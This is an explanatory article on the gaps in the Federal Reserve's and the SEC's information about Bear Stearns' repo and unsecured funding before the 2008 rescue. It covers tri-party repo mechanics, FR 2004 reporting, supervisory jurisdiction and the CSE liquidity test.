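# What the Federal Reserve did not know about investment bank funding before the Bear Stearns rescue

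## How investment banks borrowed and which agency watched them

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, lent money to keep Bear Stearns, the country's fifth-largest investment bank, out of bankruptcy. The Fed had to decide overnight whether to lend, although it did not supervise the firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised Bear Stearns and had received its monthly and quarterly financial filings for more than two years. Officials and auditors have since disagreed about what went wrong. The Fed may have lacked information, the SEC may have had it but tested for the wrong event, or the SEC may have lacked the power or the will to act on it. Each explanation depends on how investment banks borrowed and which agency had the right to examine them.

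### Where the cash came from

An investment bank in 2007 was a group of companies under one parent, the holding company. Its main subsidiaries were broker-dealers, companies registered to trade securities for customers and for themselves. The group held a large amount of securities, lent to its customers, and borrowed nearly all the money for both.

Part of that borrowing was unsecured, meaning the lender took no collateral. It included long-term bonds and commercial paper, which consists of notes that fall due within weeks or months. At Bear Stearns, the parent company did most of the unsecured borrowing and passed the money to its subsidiaries. Bear Stearns' *Financial Report* for the year to 30 November 2007 reported long-term debt of $68.5 billion, with an average maturity of 4.3 years. A bondholder who loses faith in the firm can sell the bond but cannot demand early repayment, whereas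 a holder of commercial paper can decline to buy another note when the current one falls due.

The rest of the market borrowing was mostly secured, and the main instrument was the repurchase agreement, or repo. Copeland, Duffie and colleagues give a simple example in *Key Mechanics of The U.S. Tri-Party Repo Market*. A dealer sells securities worth $100 for $95 in cash and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, for $95 plus interest. This is in effect a $95 loan with the securities as collateral. The $5 difference, called the "haircut", protects the lender if the securities lose value.

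Repo lets a dealer hold far more securities than its own money could buy. Copeland, Martin and Walker (2010), in *The Tri-Party Repo Market before the 2010 Reforms*, describe a dealer with $1 billion of capital that faces a 5 percent haircut. It buys $1 billion of securities and borrows $950 million against them, buys more securities with that cash, borrows $902.5 million against those, and so on. Its purchases add up to $1 billion divided by 0.05, or $20 billion. That is an upper bound, since it leaves the dealer with nothing in reserve.

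Many lenders do not want to receive, value and store collateral every day. In a tri-party repo, a clearing bank does this for them. It holds the securities, prices them, applies the haircut and moves the cash between accounts on its own books. The two tri-party clearing banks in the United States were JPMorgan Chase, which cleared for Bear Stearns, and Bank of New York Mellon. More than 4,000 firms lent in this market, but the ten largest supplied about 60 percent of the money. Money market mutual funds supplied between a quarter and a third. The market peaked at $2.8 trillion, most of it lent overnight.

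The clearing bank was also a lender. Between 8:00 and 8:30 each morning it "unwound" the repos by returning the cash to the lenders and the securities to the dealer, even where a repo still had days to run. The dealer could then trade and deliver its securities, but it had no overnight funding until the new repos settled near the end of the day, so the clearing bank financed it in the meantime. According to Copeland, Duffie and colleagues, a clearing bank's exposure to a single dealer could routinely exceed $100 billion. The bank had the right to refuse the unwind if it feared that the dealer might fail that day, which some market participants had not understood before the crisis. Refusal would almost certainly have forced the dealer into default, because it could not have delivered securities it had promised to others. A dealer could therefore fail if either the money funds or its clearing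 bank stopped lending to it. The two clearing banks did not move to committed credit lines, capped at 10 percent of a dealer's tri-party book, until 2014, according to Liberty Street Economics (2014), the New York Fed's blog.

Investment banks also got funding from their customers. Hedge funds kept cash and securities with a broker-dealer that cleared their trades and lent to them, and the broker could often pledge a client's securities again in the tri-party market. If it had lent the client $90 against $100 of securities and could borrow $95 against the same securities, it had $5 of cash to use elsewhere. Bear Stearns listed higher balances owed to customers among its main sources of operating cash in 2007. A broker loses this money when the client leaves, and hedge funds were withdrawing it in March 2008.

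To cover all these claims, the parent kept a liquidity pool of $17.4 billion at the end of November 2007, all in bank deposits, money market funds and similar short-term investments. Management had sized the pool for events such as a two-notch cut in the firm's credit rating, customers drawing on promised loans, and larger haircuts on secured borrowing. The firm's stress plan defined a liquidity crisis as a loss of "uncommitted, unsecured, confidence-sensitive funding", an assumption close to the one in the SEC's liquidity rules.

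That definition reflected Bear Stearns's decision, from late 2006, to replace short-term unsecured debt with repo and other secured loans, because it believed a lender with collateral had less reason to stop lending. In fiscal 2007 it paid down a net $14.1 billion of short-term unsecured borrowing. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, found that participants across the market also believed tri-party repo was a durable source of funding.

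The belief was wrong, though the evidence on how repo lenders behave under stress is mixed. Copeland, Martin and Walker found that tri-party haircuts barely moved between July 2008 and early 2010. Some large lenders cared more about the borrower than the collateral, and preferred to withdraw rather than ask for better terms. If that is the general pattern, a supervisor who watches haircuts will get very little warning of a run. But their data begin four months after the Bear Stearns rescue, when an emergency Fed facility was already available to the dealers. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Bear Stearns's repo lenders increasingly asked for more collateral and higher interest over the autumn of 2007, so there was some warning in that case.

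### Capital and liquidity

Capital is what would remain for the owners if the firm sold its assets at their stated value and paid its debts. Liquidity is the ability to make the payments due today. A firm can have enough of one and not of the other, and Bear Stearns' balance sheet at 30 November 2007 illustrates how this can happen. Most of the figures below come from its annual report. The total for secured borrowing, "over $130 billion", comes from *Liquidity Runs*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking. The figure for short-term unsecured debt comes from Global Custodian (2007), reporting on the credit rating agency Fitch. The row for customers' balances and other liabilities is the remainder.

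| Assets | $ billion | Liabilities and equity | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity pool | 17.4 | Repo and other secured borrowing | about 130 |
| Securities, loans to customers, other assets | 378.0 | Short-term unsecured debt | 12.8 |
| | | Long-term debt | 68.5 |
| | | Customers' balances and other liabilities | about 172 |
| | | Equity (capital) | 11.8 |
| **Total** | **395.4** | **Total** | **395.4** |

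On these figures, the firm's assets exceeded its debts by $11.8 billion. But if every secured lender declined to renew on the same morning, Bear Stearns would get its collateral back and owe $130 billion in cash. The pool would cover $17.4 billion, and the firm would have to sell securities to raise the other $112.6 billion. If it couldn't complete the sales before the payments fell due, it would default, whatever the securities were worth. If it sold them at 5 percent below their stated value, it would have to sell securities stated at $118.5 billion and would lose $5.9 billion, half its equity. At 10 percent below, it would lose $12.5 billion and be insolvent.

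The example is extreme, but it shows why liquidity and capital are hard to separate in a crisis. A firm that has to sell assets at a loss to raise cash can use up its capital. Money and Banking argues that thin capital can also cause a run. Equity was only 3.0 percent of assets, which gave lenders good reason to run well before losses had consumed it. A regulator who accepts this argument will ask for more capital, while one who sees the run as a loss of confidence in a sound firm will ask for a larger pool of liquid assets. The balance sheet does not show which view is right, because nobody outside the firm could be sure what its mortgage securities would sell for.

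Bear Stearns's own liquidity measure also showed no sign of trouble. It compared the firm's cash and the borrowing value of its unpledged securities with the unsecured debt due over the next twelve months, so it left out repo debt. The firm aimed for at least 110 percent and stood at 152 percent in November 2007, even without its bank credit line. Regulated subsidiaries held $11.2 billion of the $16.3 billion in unpledged securities, and the parent could not count on all of that $11.2 billion.

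### What banks had and investment banks did not

A commercial bank faces the same risk, because its depositors can ask for their money at any time while its loans last for years. Two public arrangements protect it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees deposits up to a limit, so most depositors have no reason to run. A bank that is short of cash can also go to the Fed's discount window, which the Congressional Research Service's *Bear Stearns* (2008) described as the channel for direct short-term loans to commercial banks against collateral. The window makes the Fed the banks' lender of last resort, meaning that it lends when nobody else will.

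Banks used the Fed's discount window sparingly. In the seven decades to 2007, their borrowing never averaged more than $8 billion in any month, according to Money and Banking's *Ten Years After Bear* (2018). When the crisis began in 2007, the Fed halved the extra interest it charged on these loans, from one percentage point above its target rate to half a point. The cut had little effect because banks feared the stigma of borrowing. Still, banks' creditors knew the window was available.

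Investment banks had no such access. Bear Stearns owned a small insured bank in New Jersey, the Custodial Trust Company, but Fed rules restricted what a group could borrow from its insured affiliate. Later in 2008 the Fed made a temporary exception for the remaining investment banks, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Traditionally, the Fed would lend to banks, and the banks would lend to everybody else. After the stock market crash of October 1987, the president of the New York Fed pressed the large banks to keep lending to securities firms. In 1998 his successor brought together the heads of the largest financial firms to rescue the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management with their own money. This indirect method suited a system in which banks did most of the lending, but their share of US financial intermediation fell from 70 percent in 1985 to 34 percent in 2007.

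As an exception, Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, added in 1932, let the Fed lend against collateral to "any individual, partnership or corporation" in "unusual and exigent circumstances". At least five of the Federal Reserve Board's seven governors normally had to approve, but a separate clause allowed fewer when members were unavailable. In March 2008 two seats were vacant and one governor was abroad, so four votes were enough. Until then, the Fed had not lent under the provision since the Great Depression. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later barred the Fed from using it to rescue an individual non-bank.

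Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allowed the Fed to lend to investment banks but did not require it to supervise them. The Fed could therefore lend to a firm whose collateral and cash position it had never had reason to examine.

### Who supervised whom in 2007

Each company's legal form determined which agency regulated it. The SEC regulated broker-dealers under federal securities law, with two main rules. The net capital rule required a broker-dealer to hold enough liquid resources to satisfy claims promptly, and the customer protection rule required it to safeguard the cash and securities it held for customers. Neither rule applied to the parent company, where Bear Stearns did its unsecured borrowing and kept its liquidity pool.

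The SEC supervised investment banks' parent companies through its Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) program, a voluntary program dating from 2004 that covered the whole group. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), by the SEC Office of Inspector General, describes two motives for joining. Members' broker-dealers could calculate required capital by a more favorable method, and the European Union threatened restrictions on US securities groups that had no consolidated supervisor at home. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley came under SEC supervision this way. Citigroup and JPMorgan also joined, but they were bank holding companies, so the SEC left supervision of those two groups to the Fed.

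For Bear Stearns the result was the following map.

| Part of the group | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| US broker-dealers | SEC, by law |
| Holding company and group as a whole | SEC, by the firm's consent, from 2005 |
| London broker-dealers | UK Financial Services Authority |
| Bear Stearns Bank plc, Dublin | Ireland's Financial Regulator |
| Custodial Trust Company, New Jersey | FDIC |

The Fed is not in the table, though it dealt with Bear Stearns regularly. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York carries out monetary policy by trading with a group of banks and securities firms called primary dealers, which included Bear Stearns' broker-dealer. These dealers also supplied most of the collateral in the tri-party market. The SEC had the right to inspect the parent company's books, and trading with the firm did not make the New York Fed its supervisor.

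No agency oversaw the whole repo market. Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary at the time, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it had grown quickly "with no single regulator having a purview of it". JPMorgan, Bear Stearns' clearing bank, had the closest thing to a daily overview of the firm's secured funding. The Congressional Research Service noted that JPMorgan knew the firm's collateral position from its clearing work, which is one reason Bear Stearns turned to it for help. The Fed supervised JPMorgan, but that does not mean it had the same information about Bear Stearns.

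### Chronology

The SEC Office of Inspector General placed the first date, the hedge funds' collapse, in June 2007, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission placed it in July. The last date is that of the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008).

- **June 2007:** failure of two Bear Stearns hedge funds
- **14 to 16 March 2008:** Fed loan to Bear Stearns and agreed sale to JPMorgan
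- **7 July 2008:** information-sharing memorandum between the SEC and the Federal Reserve Board
- **15 September 2008:** Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy
- **26 September 2008:** end of the CSE program

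## The view that the Fed lacked the data and the right to demand it

On 3 April 2008 a senator asked Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, when he had learned that Bear Stearns was close to insolvency. He replied that "we are not the supervisor of Bear Stearns". The Fed had been monitoring the markets and had about 24 hours' warning, according to the transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *Financial Regulators* (2010). Those who blame a lack of information argue that the Fed had to decide whether to lend to a firm it had no right to examine, and so lacked much of the information it needed.

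Timothy Geithner, who arranged the rescue loan as president of the New York Fed, concluded in July 2008 that the Fed, as lender of last resort, "should play an important role in the consolidated supervision" of the institutions on which financial markets depend, according to remarks collected in Wrightson's *payments systems*. Consolidated supervision means oversight of a whole group, including the parent. Henry Paulson's Treasury had already proposed in March that the Fed become a "market stability regulator". The plan would give the Fed broad access to information about the health of financial institutions, according to ProgramBusiness' *Bernanke Testifies Before Congress on Banking Regulatory Reforms* (2008).

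### Why a lender needs to know the borrower beforehand

A lender of last resort exists to help firms that are short of cash but still worth more than they owe. The traditional reason, which Geithner (2008) gave in *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures in Financial Markets*, is that forced sales can make such a firm insolvent, and the falling prices hurt other firms that own similar assets. If the firm is already insolvent, a loan lets the first creditors to leave recover all their money and passes the loss to those who remain, possibly including the central bank.

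The Fed therefore has to judge solvency, and in March 2008 it had one night to do so. The New York Fed sent examiners to look at Bear Stearns's books, and officials decided what to do on a 5 a.m. conference call. Geithner later told the Senate Banking Committee that if the Fed's lending facility for investment banks had existed earlier, he would have been very uncomfortable lending to the firm "given what we knew at that time".

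The Fed also has to value the collateral, and for banks it does much of this work in advance. Geithner told the senators that financial institutions typically keep several hundred billion dollars of collateral at the New York Fed in case they need to borrow, and that a permanent team values it. For the sale to JPMorgan, the Fed agreed to lend against about $30 billion of Bear Stearns' assets, valued at prices Bear Stearns itself had set on 14 March. It brought in the asset manager BlackRock on the Sunday afternoon to advise on the assets. Bernanke said this advice gave him reasonable comfort that the Fed would recover its money, but he did not know how the firm had priced individual securities.

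The terms of a loan depend on how fast cash is leaving the borrower and which lenders may withdraw next. According to Geithner, by Sunday 16 March the Fed could feasibly buy more time only through open-ended lending while customers and counterparties withdrew at an accelerating pace. A lender cannot cap such a loan without an estimate of the remaining withdrawals. The Fed chose instead to finance JPMorgan's purchase of Bear Stearns, and JPMorgan agreed to bear the first $1 billion of any loss. The parties needed another week to settle the details.

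The last step in the argument is that Fed support creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Lenders who expect the Fed to support investment banks have less reason to check how those banks are run. In *Financial Regulation and Financial Stability*, Bernanke (2008) acknowledged that the decision to lend to primary dealers could weaken market discipline unless regulation offset the effect. In written answers to the Senate committee, he said that supervisors could limit the damage, for example by requiring more capital or liquidity.

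Another agency could pass on the information needed to judge solvency, value collateral and set terms. Limiting moral hazard, however, requires the power to make a firm change its behavior before it gets into trouble. Someone who worries mainly about information could therefore accept a good agreement to share it and leave supervision where it was.

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, took roughly that position. He told the Senate Banking Committee in writing that a lender has an interest in monitoring a borrower's health but typically does not regulate or manage the borrower. He added that some holding company supervisors, in the United States and abroad, do not lend at all. The comparison with an ordinary lender is imperfect because such a lender can turn away a borrower whose accounts it has not seen, while Fed officials believed in March 2008 that refusing to lend would damage the whole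 economy. This shows that some supervisor should limit the risks with the Fed's possible losses in mind, but not that the supervisor has to be the Fed.

### What the Fed received before March 2008

The Fed's main regular source on Bear Stearns was the FR 2004, a set of six reports that every primary dealer filed. The weekly financing report gave the dealer's position at the close of business each Wednesday and was due by 4 p.m. on Thursday. The figures for Wednesday 12 March 2008 were therefore due a few hours before the Fed learned that Bear Stearns expected to file for bankruptcy, and they could not have included the withdrawals of the 13th.

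The content was a much bigger problem than the timing. The Federal Reserve's *Instructions for Preparing the FR 2004 Primary Government Securities Dealers Reports* (2007) set out what dealers had to report. The entry on interest rates below comes from its *Supporting Statement for the Government Securities Dealers Reports* (2007).

| What a lender to Bear Stearns would want to know | What the FR 2004 contained in 2007 |
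|---|---|
| The parent's liquidity pool | Nothing; the reports covered the broker-dealer and the subsidiaries consolidated with it |
| When its repos fell due | Three classes: overnight, continuing (no end date, and either side could end it on demand) and term |
| Who its lenders were | No names |
| The haircuts it faced | Cash raised, without the market value of the collateral |
| The interest it paid on repo | Nothing after January 2004 |
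| The collateral it used | Treasury, agency, mortgage-backed and corporate securities, but no municipal bonds, foreign securities or most other asset-backed securities |

The maturity classes were too broad to show how soon a dealer might run out of cash. "Term" meant any loan with a fixed life of more than one business day, so a two-day repo and a one-year repo fell into the same class. The report also covered only the broker-dealer, not the rest of its group, and treated a loan from a sister company as a deal with an outsider.

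The FR 2004 had these gaps because the Fed used it to follow the market for government securities. According to the Federal Reserve, one aim of the report in the early 1960s was to appraise the risks that individual dealers were taking, but the Fed later dropped several items that might have helped with this. In 2004 it deleted the average interest rate that dealers paid on repo. In 2007 it removed a breakdown of financing between broker-dealers and all other counterparties because it considered the type of transaction "more useful information than the identity of the counterparty".

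The 2007 change probably made little difference to Bear Stearns, since the breakdown had only two categories and covered particular Treasury securities. Deleting repo rates may have mattered more, because Bear Stearns' lenders were asking for higher interest in the autumn of 2007 and a weekly average might have shown it.

The Fed expanded the reports after the crisis. From January 2010 it could add up to ten ad hoc questions to the daily report when it needed critical information quickly, and in 2013 it added more types of collateral and more contract terms, according to the Federal Reserve (2014). Crane Data, which covers money market funds, quoted a J.P. Morgan analyst as saying that the redesigned reports gave financing figures by maturity "for the first time ever".

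The Fed could have made such changes earlier. Filing was a condition of being a primary dealer, and the 2007 revision took eleven weeks from public notice to final approval and drew no public comments. This weakens the claim that the Fed had no right to demand more data, at least from the broker-dealer. It is less clear that the Fed could have used the same condition to demand the parent company's liquidity figures.

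The Fed's other sources were less systematic. Primary dealers had to give the New York Fed's trading desk market information and commentary, and in the week of 10 March the New York Fed was hearing rumors about Bear Stearns. The Fed could learn from traders' talk that lenders were nervous, but not how long a firm's cash would last.

Staff from the Fed, the Treasury, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission also met in an Interagency Working Group, which used FR 2004 data to watch for irregularities in the Treasury market. Separately, the New York Fed led the SEC and other supervisors in a review of how large financial firms managed risk. Neither effort was meant to track a single firm's cash.

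### The 1992 decision and the law of 1999

The New York Fed once knew more about the primary dealers. It checked them against its own financial standards and sent staff on regular inspection visits. Its *Administration of Relationships with Primary Dealers*, published on 22 January 1992, ended this "dealer surveillance".

The more important of its two reasons was the public impression that "the Fed is in effect the regulator of the primary dealer firms". Being a primary dealer had come to look like a mark of quality, although the New York Fed had never had formal authority over these firms. The other reason was that the Fed and the Treasury were automating their auctions and trading and wanted to open the system to more dealers.

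The New York Fed added that it considered existing regulation adequate and could protect itself against losses without the inspections. From then on, it would assess dealers the way any well-informed firm assesses its trading partners. Broker-dealers had to hold at least $50 million in capital and stay above the regulators' warning levels, and the New York Fed still expected periodic reports on their capital. If the capital rules did not cover a dealer's parent company, the New York Fed would also consider whether the parent had enough capital. It set no similar test for liquidity.

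The policy made sense for an institution that only traded with the dealers, because it could stop trading with one that looked weak. An emergency lender has to lend when everyone else has stopped, and the New York Fed did not discuss that role in 1992.

The decision is also in tension with the moral hazard argument of 2008. In 1992 the New York Fed pulled back from monitoring the dealers because it worried that monitoring made them look officially approved. In 2008 Fed officials argued that lending to these firms required closer supervision. Both concerns are reasonable, but a central bank that supervises possible borrowers to limit moral hazard has to accept that those firms may look officially approved.

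It is hard to say how much the Fed lost when the New York Fed stopped inspecting government securities dealers in 1992. The inspections may never have covered a parent company's liquidity pool. But the New York Fed had been visiting these firms regularly, and no law required it to stop.

The law did keep the Fed from supervising the parent companies. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 allowed banks, securities firms and insurers to combine under one parent, with the Fed as the parent's supervisor. But the Fed had jurisdiction only if the group controlled a bank, as defined in the Bank Holding Company Act. None of the five investment banks met that condition, even though some owned small deposit-taking companies, so their parents remained outside the Fed's supervision after 1999.

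Even within bank-owned groups, the Act required the Fed to rely as far as possible on the SEC's examinations of securities subsidiaries. Bernanke (2008), in *Regulatory restructuring*, told Congress that it might have to change existing provisions so that regulators could assess and limit the risks in those subsidiaries. Two days earlier, he had said that supervision of bank-affiliated dealers concentrated on protecting the group's insured banks. Had Bear Stearns belonged to such a group, the Fed would have had a right to the parent's books, but it might still not have looked closely at the broker-dealer's repo lenders.

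### Why the Fed did not learn more from the clearing banks

The main objection to the Fed's account is that the Fed supervised the banks that financed Bear Stearns every day. JPMorgan, as clearing bank, had records of the firm's tri-party lenders and the amounts they lent, and the Fed could have asked for them.

There is some evidence that the Fed knew part of this. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2008 that the Fed had access to the clearing banks' repo data and the SEC did not. Cox did not dispute this when the Senate Banking Committee asked him about the passage in a written question. He replied that before 13 March the New York Fed had been informing staff at the SEC, which supervised Bear Stearns, about developments that affected the firm's ability to borrow. He did not say how detailed this information was.

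The first of three replies from the Fed's defenders is that examiners looked at clearing banks to protect the clearing banks. Bernanke said in July 2008 that the Fed had been working on a plan for a loss of confidence in one of the two clearing banks. The Bear Stearns crisis showed that the Fed also needed plans for a sudden loss of confidence in a large borrower. The focus on protecting clearing banks explains why the Fed might not have asked the right questions, but it is not evidence that the Fed lacked the authority to ask them.

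The second reply concerns legal authority. Bernanke said that the Fed oversaw payment and settlement systems through "a patchwork of authorities", mostly derived from its role as a bank supervisor, and through moral suasion (official persuasion without legal force). This fairly describes the Fed's power to change how the repo market worked, but it is a weaker excuse for not requesting records from a bank the Fed already examined.

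The third reply is the most convincing. The clearing banks could probably have told the Fed who was lending to Bear Stearns in the tri-party market and on what terms. But their records could not show the parent's liquidity pool, its unsecured debt, how much cash hedge funds might withdraw, or whether the firm was solvent. JPMorgan had handled the firm's collateral for years. Yet Geithner testified that on the morning of 16 March, after JPMorgan had examined the firm as a possible buyer, JPMorgan's executives said they had become significantly more concerned about the scale of Bear Stearns's risks.

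### Whether the Fed asked the SEC

The SEC held the parent company's liquidity figures, so it was the obvious place for the Fed to get them. Geithner's prepared testimony does not mention an earlier request for them or a refusal, so it does not show whether the Fed asked and was turned down or never asked.

Cox told the Senate Banking Committee that the SEC and the New York Fed had been in close contact from August 2007, through visits to the New York Fed's offices, regular conference calls and many emails. In the week of 10 March the New York Fed passed on the rumors it was hearing, and the SEC supplied information on Bear Stearns' operations and finances. The two agencies met on Wednesday 12 March to discuss the firm. Cox had an interest in making the relationship sound close, but he gave this account with Bernanke and Geithner on the same panel. His testimony makes it less likely that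 the SEC refused outright to share data, though it does not rule that out. Calls and meetings are also different from a regular supply of figures, which might have prompted the Fed to ask questions sooner.

The Fed gained access quickly once it had begun lending. On 17 March, at the SEC's request, New York Fed examiners went into the major investment banks. By 3 April Bernanke told the senators that "we have the information we need". Congress had passed no new law, but the firms had a good reason to cooperate because they could now borrow from the Fed. The access depended on the SEC's consent and on an emergency lending facility, which Bernanke said the Fed would have to close once conditions returned to normal.

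### What the Fed asked Congress for

In July 2008, the week the two agencies signed their information-sharing memorandum, Bernanke asked Congress to consider a more permanent arrangement, in which the law would require consolidated supervision of the investment banks, which was still voluntary, and let the regulator set standards for capital, liquidity and risk management. He did not say that the regulator should be the Fed. Later that month, Geithner went further and said that the lender of last resort should have an important role in this supervision.

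Bernanke asked for one new power for the Fed, explicit authority to oversee the payment and settlement systems that mattered most to financial stability. Many other major central banks already had this authority. It could have given the Fed firmer grounds to question the clearing banks about tri-party repo.

He also suggested a formal procedure for winding down a failing securities firm, with the Treasury in a leading role because public money might be at stake. He said the Fed had helped finance the sale of Bear Stearns only because no government body had a tool for an orderly liquidation. With better data, the Fed would have known more about the firm it was lending to, but the government would still have had no other way to deal with the failure.

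Bernanke also said in his speech of 8 July that neither the firms nor their regulators had anticipated that investment banks could lose access to secured financing. If that included the Fed, the lack of data explains less of what it missed, because its staff could have seen every figure in the SEC's files in 2007 and still concluded that Bear Stearns had enough cash.

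## The view that the SEC had the data but tested for the wrong event

Unlike the Fed, the SEC had liquidity figures for Bear Stearns's parent company, and it required the firm to pass a liquidity stress test. The firm was still passing in the week it collapsed. On this view, the test was at fault because it assumed that lenders would keep renewing loans backed by good collateral.

### Why the investment banks joined the program

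The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 offered investment banks voluntary SEC supervision of the whole group, but only if the group owned no US bank. Only Lazard chose it. The four largest investment banks did not qualify because they owned specialized banks, such as savings banks, according to *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in the Credit Markets* (Sirri 2008). Erik Sirri, an economist, headed the SEC division responsible for the CSE program from 2006 to 2009.

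The SEC built the program on its existing power to set capital rules for broker-dealers. It let a large broker-dealer calculate its capital by a new method if the parent company agreed to supervision of the whole group. Sirri called this "a significant regulatory extrapolation" that the SEC had thought necessary to fill a gap in the law.

Under the standard rule, a broker-dealer calculated its capital by subtracting a fixed percentage from the value of each type of security. The alternative allowed it to subtract possible losses estimated with its own models instead. The models relied on value at risk, the loss a firm expects not to exceed over a given period, with a given probability. Sirri (2021), in *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview*, described the program as a trade in which the firms got the new calculation, while the SEC could see the parent company's risks and require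 a liquidity pool at the parent.

The firms also wanted to avoid European restrictions. Under a 2002 European Union directive on financial conglomerates, a US firm without a supervisor for the whole group faced extra capital charges or the expense of a separate European holding company. The EU accepted the SEC's program as equivalent to its own supervision.

Any of the firms could also have satisfied the EU by buying a small commercial bank, which would have brought the whole group under the Fed. Sirri said the firms did not want the Fed as their supervisor. The Fed's lack of access to them was therefore partly their own choice.

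### What the SEC received from Bear Stearns

Every month Bear Stearns calculated a capital ratio for the whole group under the standards of the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors. The SEC expected a ratio of at least 10 percent, the level at which the Fed considered a bank holding company well capitalized. Bear Stearns reported 14.4 percent for the end of January 2008 and an estimated 13.5 percent for the end of February (Cox 2008, *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance on Liquidity Management*). These figures are much higher than the firm's 3 percent ratio of equity to total assets because the Basel standards give safer assets a lower weight.

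The parent also reported periodically on its market, credit and liquidity risks, and had to warn the SEC if its capital was likely to fall below the minimum. SEC staff met the firm's risk managers every month.

It is less clear when the SEC began to follow the firm's liquidity every day. The SEC Office of Inspector General said daily monitoring began with the collapse of the two Bear Stearns hedge funds in summer 2007. It cited a press statement of 14 March, but in that statement the SEC (2008) claimed daily monitoring only "in recent weeks".

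A third account comes from the SEC's *Bear Stearns Liquidity Pool Inspection* (2007), staff notes of a meeting with the firm's treasurers. The notes are dated 4 March 2007, which must be a slip for 2008, since they describe events of January 2008. According to the notes, Bear Stearns began sending the SEC a daily liquidity report after its liquidity pool fell below the required minimum at the end of that month. The SEC may well have watched the firm more closely from the summer of 2007, but the strongest evidence of daily reporting covers only about the last six weeks before the rescue.

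The daily report summarized the parent's liquidity at the close of business, so it was a good source on the size of the pool but not necessarily on the lenders. Bear Stearns's treasurers also used a daily funding report that covered secured and unsecured borrowing due within a year. The SEC's staff obtained the funding report for 8 March 2008, but the notes contain no mention of the staff receiving it regularly.

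Some of Bear Stearns's secured loans were "evergreen" facilities, in which a lender has to give notice, for example six months, before it can start getting its money back. A cancellation would have given the SEC months of warning that funding was about to shrink. The SEC Office of Inspector General asked the SEC's staff whether they had known of any cancellations but could not establish what they knew.

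### The liquidity rule

The SEC required each parent company to have enough liquidity of its own to meet its expected payments for at least one year without access to unsecured funding. The firms worked out the details in their own scenarios, which the SEC's staff reviewed. Cox said the main assumptions were that the parent would receive no new unsecured loans and would have to repay existing ones as they fell due. Firms generally also assumed that they would not raise cash by selling assets.

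The rule did not let the parent count cash held inside a regulated subsidiary, because in a crisis the subsidiary's own regulator would probably stop the parent from taking it out. Bear Stearns kept separate pools of cash in its two main US broker-dealers and its London one, and left all three out of the parent's figure.

The test was much milder on secured funding. According to Sirri's (2009) *Testimony Concerning Lessons Learned in Risk Management Oversight at Federal Financial Regulators*, the firms had to estimate how much a prudent lender would advance against each asset in a bad market. The test therefore allowed haircuts to rise but assumed that the lender would still renew the loan.

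In simplified form, a firm passed if

L ≥ U + H + C

where L is the parent's liquidity pool, U is the unsecured debt due within a year, H is the extra cash needed if repo lenders demand larger haircuts, and C is other possible payments, such as loans the firm has promised to customers. The formula has no term for repo that lenders refuse to renew.

The SEC also required each firm's pool to hold at least $10 billion in cash or highly liquid securities, under agreements it made with the UK's Financial Services Authority in April 2006. The minimum for Bear Stearns was $5 billion because it was the smallest firm.

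### How a firm could pass and still run out of cash

In an invented example, a firm has a pool of $18 billion, unsecured debt of $12 billion due within the year, and overnight repo of $60 billion. For simplicity, haircuts do not change and the firm has no other commitments. Within a few days, before any of the unsecured debt falls due, lenders decline to renew a quarter of the repo and customers withdraw $5 billion.

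| | One-year test | Run lasting a few days |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity pool | 18 | 18 |
| Unsecured debt falling due | −12 | 0 |
| Repo not renewed | 0 | −15 |
| Customer withdrawals | 0 | −5 |
| **Cash left** | **6** | **−2** |

The firm passes the test with 6 to spare and is 2 short within days, although three quarters of its repo lenders have stayed.

The lenders who leave do return their collateral, which is worth at least the 15 they had lent. If the firm could turn it into cash the same day, it would have no shortage. There are several reasons why it may not be able to:

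- Another lender has to accept the securities, and the rumor that drove away the first lender has probably reached the others.
- A sale brings in cash only when the trade settles, and a hurried sale may be at a loss.
- The firm may have received the securities from a customer as collateral for a loan that still has time to run. It then has to give them back when the customer repays.
- If the securities belong to a regulated subsidiary, the cash from selling them may be trapped there.

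John Stacconi, a Bear Stearns treasury official, told the SEC that the firm's trading desks could not borrow against a newly bought security until the next day. The firm was still building a system to locate its unpledged securities, and its treasurers wanted to be able to forecast cash needs and arrange secured loans within the same day. Bear Stearns therefore also had to use its pool as operating cash.

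A stricter test would have reduced the invented firm's profit from the same securities. To cover its unsecured debt, the lost repo and the customer withdrawals together, the firm would have needed a pool of 32 instead of 18. It could also have passed by borrowing for longer terms, but longer loans usually cost more.

### How Bear Stearns scored

Bear Stearns continuously met the liquidity requirement, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General. Its liquidity pool grew from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, more than four times the minimum. These figures came from Bear Stearns, and the auditors did not recalculate them, check their accuracy, or visit the firm to examine its finances.

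The SEC's own inspection notes contradict the finding of continuous compliance. Around 29 January 2008, the pool was $4.8 billion, $0.2 billion below the minimum.

| Date | Parent's pool, $ billion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | 7.6 | SEC Office of Inspector General |
| 30 November 2007 | 17.4 | Bear Stearns's annual report |
| About 29 January 2008 | 4.8 | SEC inspection notes |
| 31 January 2008 | 8.4 | Cox |
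| 7 February 2008 | 16.1 | Cox |
| 5 and 6 March 2008 | 21.0 | Cox |

The cause was an accounting error. One of the firm's broker-dealers had recorded that the parent owed it $3 billion, when it actually owed the parent $3 billion, and the parent paid. Bear Stearns reported the breach to the SEC and promised to correct the process. Stacconi said that if the firm had known, it would have limited the payment to leave $5 billion in the pool.

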